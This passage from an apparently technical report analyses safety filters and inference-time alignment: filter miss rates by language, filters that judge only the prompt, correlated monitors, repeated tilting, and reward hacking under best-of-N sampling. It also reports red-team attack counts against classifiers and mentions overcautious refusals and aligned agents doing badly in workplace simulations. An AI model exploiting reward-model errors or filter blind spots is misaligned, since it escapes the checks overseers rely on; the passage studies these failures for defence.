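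Error rates also vary with language and subject. *SalamahBench* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard caught 89.0% of unsafe Arabic answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4% and PolyGuard caught 6.7%. A majority vote among the three caught only 28.5%, because the two weaker filters usually outvoted the best one. In contrast, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that two small filters, Llama Guard 3-1B and ShieldGemma-2B, blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions and wrongly flagged 6.4% and 1.3% of harmless ones, respectively. A developer therefore needs error rates for the language and subject in which the filter will be used.

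A filter can also do well on a benchmark without properly assessing the answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested one on matched pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. The filter got only 13.9% of the pairs right because it had learned to judge the prompt. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first word, so the prompt was usually enough to predict the label. Training on more examples in which only the answer determined the label raised the filter's average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6, according to the company's own tests. This fault is especially serious for best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. A filter that judges only the prompt accepts or rejects them all, and when it accepts them, κ equals the base model's harmful mass.

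Adding a second filter helps less if both filters miss the same things. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, studied filters that check requests instead of answers. These filters were better at catching requests the model would have refused anyway than requests it would have answered, and combining them brought little improvement at the same rate of false alarms. Filters that check answers have more evidence to use and may share fewer misses, but multiplying two filters' miss rates assumes their errors are independent and probably underestimates the risk.

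A filter built for a narrow set of severe harms can be much stronger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The newest system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one, so at most 0.05% of that traffic was flagged by mistake. Paid testers looked for attacks that would draw detailed answers to most of eight dangerous questions. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts against an older version and five in 569,000 against an intermediate one. Against the newest system, over 1,700 hours of testing produced no attack that got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. These counts measure how hard it is to find an attack that works repeatedly, but not the share of harmful answers that pass the filter, which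 a developer would need to know to decide how many candidates to draw.

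## Which model should one tilt from?

All the methods described so far leave some harmful answers, and they leave more when the base model writes more. An aligned model is the obvious base because it usually writes the fewest. But the training that made it safer may also have made some good answers rarer, and it has already tilted the model towards an imperfect reward.

### What changes between the stages

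Harmful mass usually falls from pretrained to supervised to aligned models, although the prompt matters at least as much as the stage.

Good answers to ordinary questions tend to become more likely. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for one model family, SOLAR 10.7B, at all three stages. The tests measure how much probability a model gives to fixed answers, so they come close to measuring the probabilities a sampler starts from.

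| Stage | Average of four tests | MMLU (knowledge) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 64.3 | 65.5 | 45.0 |
| Supervised | 69.5 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Aligned with DPO | 72.7 | 66.0 | 67.9 |

Truthfulness rose a lot while knowledge hardly changed, so the later stages seem to have mostly made the model favour good answers it could already give.

An average can hide particular good answers that became rarer, though. A nurse who asks about fatal doses needs a frank answer, but an aligned model may have learned to refuse. If alignment cuts the probability of that answer from one in 100 to one in 10,000, best-of-N needs about 100 times more draws to find it. Lost variety also increases the number of draws needed to find different answers. If a model gives nearly the same answer 90% of the time, a hundred draws contain only about ten alternatives.

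A reward model's accuracy also depends on which base produced the answers it scores. Suppose it overrates flattering answers by 3 points and scores everything else correctly. If 0.1% of a supervised model's answers are flattering, the root-mean-square error is 0.09 points. If alignment has raised that share to 10%, the error is 0.95 points. A developer who changes the base therefore has to retest the reward model on answers from the new base.

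### Tilting an aligned model adds rewards

Suppose that π1 is the result of tilting π0 with a reward r1 at strength β1, and that a developer now tilts π1 with a second reward r2 at strength β2. Then

π2(y) ∝ π1(y) · exp(r2(y)/β2) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r1(y)/β1 + r2(y)/β2)

When a model is tilted more than once, the rewards add in the exponent, each divided by its own β, so the order of the tilts does not matter. Tilting twice with the same reward r and the same β gives an exponent of 2r/β, which is equivalent to tilting once at β/2. Tilting k times is equivalent to tilting once at β/k.

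Real alignment training doesn't reach the exact tilt for the reward it uses, but the formula still applies. If π0 and π1 give positive probability to the same answers, then π1 is exactly the tilt of π0 with the reward r1(y) = β1 · log(π1(y)/π0(y)). This implied reward includes everything the training changed, including its mistakes.

Tilting repeatedly with the same reward quickly amplifies the reward's errors. Suppose the reward overrates harmful answers by 2β and the original model produces them with probability one in 1,000.

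| Rounds | Equivalent single tilt | Harmful mass | KL from the previous round | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β | 0.73% | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 2 | β/2 | 5.2% | 0.06 nats | 0.16 nats |
| 3 | β/3 | 29% | 0.29 nats | 1.39 nats |

A developer who measures drift only from the previous round would see three small steps, even though the distance from the original model is much larger than their sum.

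If a developer knows that alignment used the same reward at strength β1 and wants a total strength of β, the second tilt should satisfy 1/β2 = 1/β − 1/β1. For β1 = 0.1 and a target of 0.08, β2 is 0.4. If the developer instead set β2 to 0.08, as if the aligned model were untilted, the total strength would be 0.044.

Two different rewards can offset each other's errors. Suppose safety training cuts the harmful mass from 1% to 0.001%, which lowers the log odds of harm by 6.9. A helpfulness reward that wrongly favours harm by 5β cancels most of that reduction, leaving the harmful mass at 0.15%. The same reward would raise the harmful mass to 60% if applied to the model before safety training.

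A second reward helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Wang and colleagues calculate the accuracy of combining m equally reliable scorers with Gaussian errors on questions with two possible answers. If the correlation between any two scorers is η and each has a mean signal of 1 and a standard deviation of σ, the best combination is right with probability Φ(√(m/(σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 1, one scorer is right 84% of the time. Two independent scorers reach 92%, but two with a correlation of 0.8 reach only 85%, and adding more scorers with that correlation never raises accuracy above 87%. An aligned model and a new reward model trained on the same preference data probably resemble the correlated pair.

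### Weighing rarer harm against rarer help

The next table compares three invented base models. For each, it shows how many draws are needed for a 95% chance of at least one good answer, and the chance that those draws include a harmful one.

| Base | Good answer | Harmful answer | Draws needed | Chance of a harmful draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
| Aligned | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 26% |
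| Aligned, very cautious | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,000,000 | almost 100% |

The aligned model needs 100 times more draws than the supervised one but is still safer, because its harmful answers have become 1,000 times rarer and its good ones only 100 times. The very cautious model gives harmful answers just as rarely as the other aligned model, but it is the worst base for finding this particular answer because its good answers have become ten times rarer than its harmful ones.

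The ratio of good to harmful answers matters in the same way for an exact tilt, which preserves the ratio when the reward scores both equally. Suppose both score 5β above everything else. Tilting the supervised base then produces good answers 38% of the time and harmful answers 38% of the time. Tilting the first aligned base produces good answers 1.5% of the time and harmful answers 0.15% of the time. A tilt about 1.75 times as strong raises the aligned model's good answers to 38% and its harmful answers to 3.8%, a tenth of the supervised model's 38%.

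All of this assumes that the reward can't distinguish the good answer from the harmful one, and that alignment made the good answer rarer for the prompt in question. If the reward is reliable, the base model's probability of giving a harmful answer matters less and the number of draws matters more. On most ordinary requests, alignment probably makes good answers more likely and harmful ones less likely, so there is no trade-off.

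### The coverage coefficient

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any sampler can get to a good target distribution π* when it can only draw answers from the base, look up their probabilities and score them with an imperfect reward model. They measure how well the base covers the target with the coverage coefficient

C = E_π*[π*(y)/π0(y)]

C is the average ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the base, taken over answers drawn from the target. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence used earlier. If the target is the base distribution conditional on giving a good answer, and the base gives a good answer with probability g, then C is 1/g. In the table above, C is 100 for the supervised base, 10,000 for the aligned one and a million for the very cautious one.

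Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on answers from the base. For any policy π with coverage coefficient C_π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|error|] ≤ √(C_π) · ε

so a small error on ordinary answers can become a large one on the answers that a policy selects. Huang and colleagues prove that some loss of this size is unavoidable. For every sampling method and every C of at least 16 that the base allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with error ε and a target with coverage coefficient at most C for which the method's average true reward falls short of the target's by at least

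¼ · √C · ε

More draws don't help, since the bound holds for any amount of computation.

The bound expresses the trade-off between the bases in points of reward. Suppose the reward model overrates harmful answers by 5 points and is otherwise correct. Its error ε is then 5·√p, where p is the harmful mass, which is 0.5 for the supervised base and 0.016 for both aligned bases. The bound is 1.25 points for the supervised base, 0.40 for the aligned base and 3.95 for the very cautious one. This ranks the bases in the same order as the chance of drawing a harmful answer. The bound is a worst case over all reward models with that error, so the loss from this particular mistake may be smaller.

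A small average loss doesn't guarantee safety, because a one-in-a-million catastrophe barely changes an average on a ten-point scale. Huang and colleagues bound the quality that a sampler loses, but a developer has to limit rare harms separately.

### Is best-of-N good enough?

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε

where R is the range of the rewards and N has to be larger than about C · log(R/ε). The first term falls as N grows, because the draws are more likely to include something as good as the target. The second rises, because more draws also turn up more answers that the reward model overrates. At the best N, and leaving out logarithms and constants, the loss grows as (R·C·ε²)^(1/3), compared with (C·ε²)^(1/2) for the best possible method. With R = 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.22 and 0.10.

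Huang and colleagues construct cases in which no choice of N closes this gap. The gap disappears, up to a logarithm, if C is at least as large as the largest value of π*/π0 for any answer. This holds when the target is the base model conditioned on a correct answer, because π*/π0 is then the same for every answer the target can give.

The paper's method, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower bound up to a constant. It uses the same weights as constrained pessimistic sampling, but without a safety filter, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. The ordinary exponential tilt has no such guarantee, and in some cases it misses the best possible rate at every β. Sampling from it exactly by rejection sampling can also take around exp(R/β) draws. For a reward range of R = 10 and β = 1, that is about 22,000 draws, while InferenceTimePessimism needs about R/β = 10 times a logarithmic factor.

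Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions in mathematics and chemistry. In one comparison on grade-school mathematics, the base was Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and both methods used 8,192 draws per question. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than the base alone, while InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9% more accurate, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N was 13.1% more accurate than the base and InferenceTimePessimism was 12.4% more accurate. So the quality of the reward model mattered much more than the choice of sampler. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because it used the best β found for each case while N stayed at 8,192.

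A reply came in March 2026. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average true reward is the wrong goal for open-ended text, because nobody observes a true reward on a numerical scale. People only compare answers. They therefore measure the win rate, the probability that a selected answer beats a fresh draw from the base, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error in the same way, as the probability ε_pw that it misorders two answers from the base. (Disagreements about ties count half.)

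Their measure of coverage is different too. For a number M, it is the part of the target's probability that remains uncovered after multiplying every base probability by M:

E_M = Σ_y max(0, π*(y) − M·π0(y))

If the target is the base model conditioned on giving a good answer, E_M is zero once M reaches 1/g. When one answer in 100 is good, this again takes about 100 draws, and when one in 10,000 is good, it takes about 10,000. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N loses at most about N·ε_pw + E_N in win rate, up to logarithms. They also prove that no sampler can in general lose less than the smallest value of M·ε_pw + E_M, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

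This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the goal and the measure of error are both different. Win rate is the less informative goal for safety, though, because a losing answer lowers it by the same amount whether the answer is dull or lethal. If a sampler returns a lethal recipe 1% of the time, its win rate falls by at most one percentage point, so "optimal" here means optimal for typical quality.

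Sriraman and Block agree that a large N can still lead to reward hacking. To address this, they propose drawing N answers and picking one at random from the top 1/M by reward. As N grows, this method approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M, so the quantilizer's cap on harm applies in the limit. They derive the quantilizer from a different starting point than Taylor did.

### Experiments that changed the reference model

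The theorems take the base as given. A few experiments have varied it, but mostly in preference training, where the base corresponds to the reference model that the new model is compared with. In theory, DPO with reference πref leads to πref · exp(r/β), so changing the reference changes the target just as changing the base of a tilt would. In practice, the trained model starts from its own weights and may stop well short of that target.

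The *sDPO* experiments used two supervised models with 7 billion parameters and gave each three different references. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Reference model | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| The supervised model itself | 68.9 | 68.4 |
| A 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model | 67.9 | 68.9 |
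| An aligned 7-billion-parameter model | 70.1 | 69.7 |

The aligned reference gave better results both times, even compared with a model ten times its size. Kim and colleagues then split the preference data into two parts, trained on one part at a time, and used the model from the first round as the reference for the second. This raised SOLAR's average from 72.7 to 74.3. They attribute the gain to the better-aligned reference, but one of their tests suggests that the order of the data mattered more. The first round used the easier dataset, and when they split the data at random instead, the average was 72.6, no better than ordinary DPO.

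They also found a reason to be careful with models trained by others. On one preference dataset, the supervised model gave the preferred answers a log probability 38.6 lower on average than the rejected ones. A model that had already trained on the same dataset gave the preferred answers a log probability 84.4 higher. A developer who downloads an aligned model often can't tell which data it was trained on, and may therefore mistake memorisation for an ability to judge answers well.

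*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reference models from all three stages of Llama-3-8B on about 61,000 preference pairs. Later stages did better, but even the aligned model gave the rejected answer a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Length may explain part of this, since longer answers have lower probabilities and the calculation doesn't correct for that.

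DPO learns too little from such pairs because it reduces its corrections once the new model does better than the reference, even if the new model still prefers the wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues propose a method that treats the reference as neutral on those pairs. When they replaced the method's aligned reference with the default supervised one, its four win rates fell by an average of 4.1 points, with individual drops ranging from 0.3 to 6.5 points.

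These results favour aligned references, but *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) shows that a narrow reference can be harmful. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model tends to lose rare behaviour. Developers often distil first and align afterwards, with the small model as the reference. Cha and Cho compared this with aligning first and then distilling.

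In the main experiment, points in a plane, drawn from eight clusters, stood in for language. A broad model had learned six of the clusters, and a distilled model three or four. The reward favoured one of the eight. Before any alignment, the broad model produced more than twice as many points with the highest rewards as the three-cluster model. Over 20 runs with each of several training methods, aligning the broad model before distilling it gave higher rewards and less variation between runs. Distilling first still gave worse results when training was longer.

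Their test on language models is weaker evidence. It compared a reference of 360 million parameters with a distilled one of 135 million, so size and coverage changed together. The reward favoured sentences to which a third, low-temperature model assigned high probability. Such a model concentrates on common sentences, so the test provides little evidence about whether a narrow reference makes rare answers harder to recover. It also did not measure safety, where a narrow reference might help because distillation may have removed some rare harmful behaviour.

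None of the studies by Kim, Yuan, Cha and their co-authors measured how often a model gave harmful answers. Their closest measure was TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. The theoretical papers by Huang, Sriraman and their co-authors do concern sampling, but Huang and colleagues' experiments measured accuracy. The earlier comparison of InferenceGuard on Alpaca and Beaver is more relevant because it applied the same sampler to a supervised model and an aligned one and measured a safety cost. The aligned base model did better, but the two models also differed in other ways.

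### Changing the temperature of the base

A developer can also adjust the base before tilting it. Wang and colleagues raise its probabilities to a power α:

π(y) ∝ π0(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β)

With α = 1 this is the ordinary tilt. A larger α sharpens the base towards its most likely answers, a smaller α flattens it, and α = 0 leaves only the reward. The usual temperature setting differs slightly because it rescales each token separately. To sample, one draws candidates from the unmodified base, adds (α − 1) · log π0(y) to r(y)/β, and picks a candidate with probability proportional to the exponential of the sum.

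Flattening is risky for safety because it favours groups of many unlikely answers. Suppose a model refuses with one fixed sentence 99.9% of the time, and the remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over 1,000 harmful answers. With no reward and α = 0.5, the exact harmful mass is 50%. With α = 2, it is about one in a billion. But sharpening also suppresses rare good answers, and on a hostile prompt it can make harmful answers more likely. If a single harmful answer has a probability of 90% and a refusal 10%, α = 2 raises the harmful mass to 98.8%.

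The same approach can blend two models. If a developer can look up probabilities under both a model and its aligned version, sampling from π0^(1−a) · π1^a applies a fraction a of the alignment. If alignment changed the probabilities of all answers within each group by the same factor, a blend halfway between the table's supervised and aligned bases gives the good answer a probability of about 0.1% and harm about 0.03%. This ratio of three to one lies between the supervised model's one to one and the aligned model's ten to one.

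Wang and colleagues choose the weights by maximising true reward on a small set of calibration prompts, and report that this makes the result more robust to a faulty reward. They tested the method on visual questions and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Like the calibration of best-of-N described earlier, the procedure would probably miss rare harms, so it could select a flatter base whose danger did not show up in calibration.

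### Choosing a base

For a public assistant, an aligned model is the best starting point, because strangers write the prompts and the reward may have unknown errors. The evidence for this is fairly good, since many tests have found lower harm rates after alignment, though few of them then applied a tilt. The reward used for the tilt should add something the alignment reward lacked, such as a separate score for harm. If the two rewards are the same, the developer should count alignment as a tilt too.

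For mathematics or code with a reliable checker, the best base is the model most likely to give a correct answer in a single draw, whatever its stage of training. A developer can measure that probability directly. The checker tests only correctness, so the developer still has to run generated code in isolation.

A supervised model may be the better base when a developer is searching for good answers that an aligned model almost never gives, provided that the developer controls the prompts and people review the results. The case for this rests on arithmetic and small experiments. The developer should first estimate how much rarer alignment has made good answers and harmful answers, and prefer the aligned model if harmful answers have become rarer by the larger factor.

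If a small model is needed to keep running costs low, limited evidence suggests that it is better to align a broad model and then distill it than to distill first and then align. Distillation may change harm rates, so the small model needs its own safety tests.

For an agent with access to real systems, an aligned model with hard limits on its actions is the cautious choice. However, this case has the least evidence, and some aligned models did badly in the workplace simulations.

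A pretrained model is seldom the right base for answering requests. It usually has the highest harmful mass of the three models, and in the SOLAR comparison it had no advantage in knowledge to make up for that. It is still useful for deliberately producing harmful text to test other models, because fewer draws are needed when the harmful mass is high.
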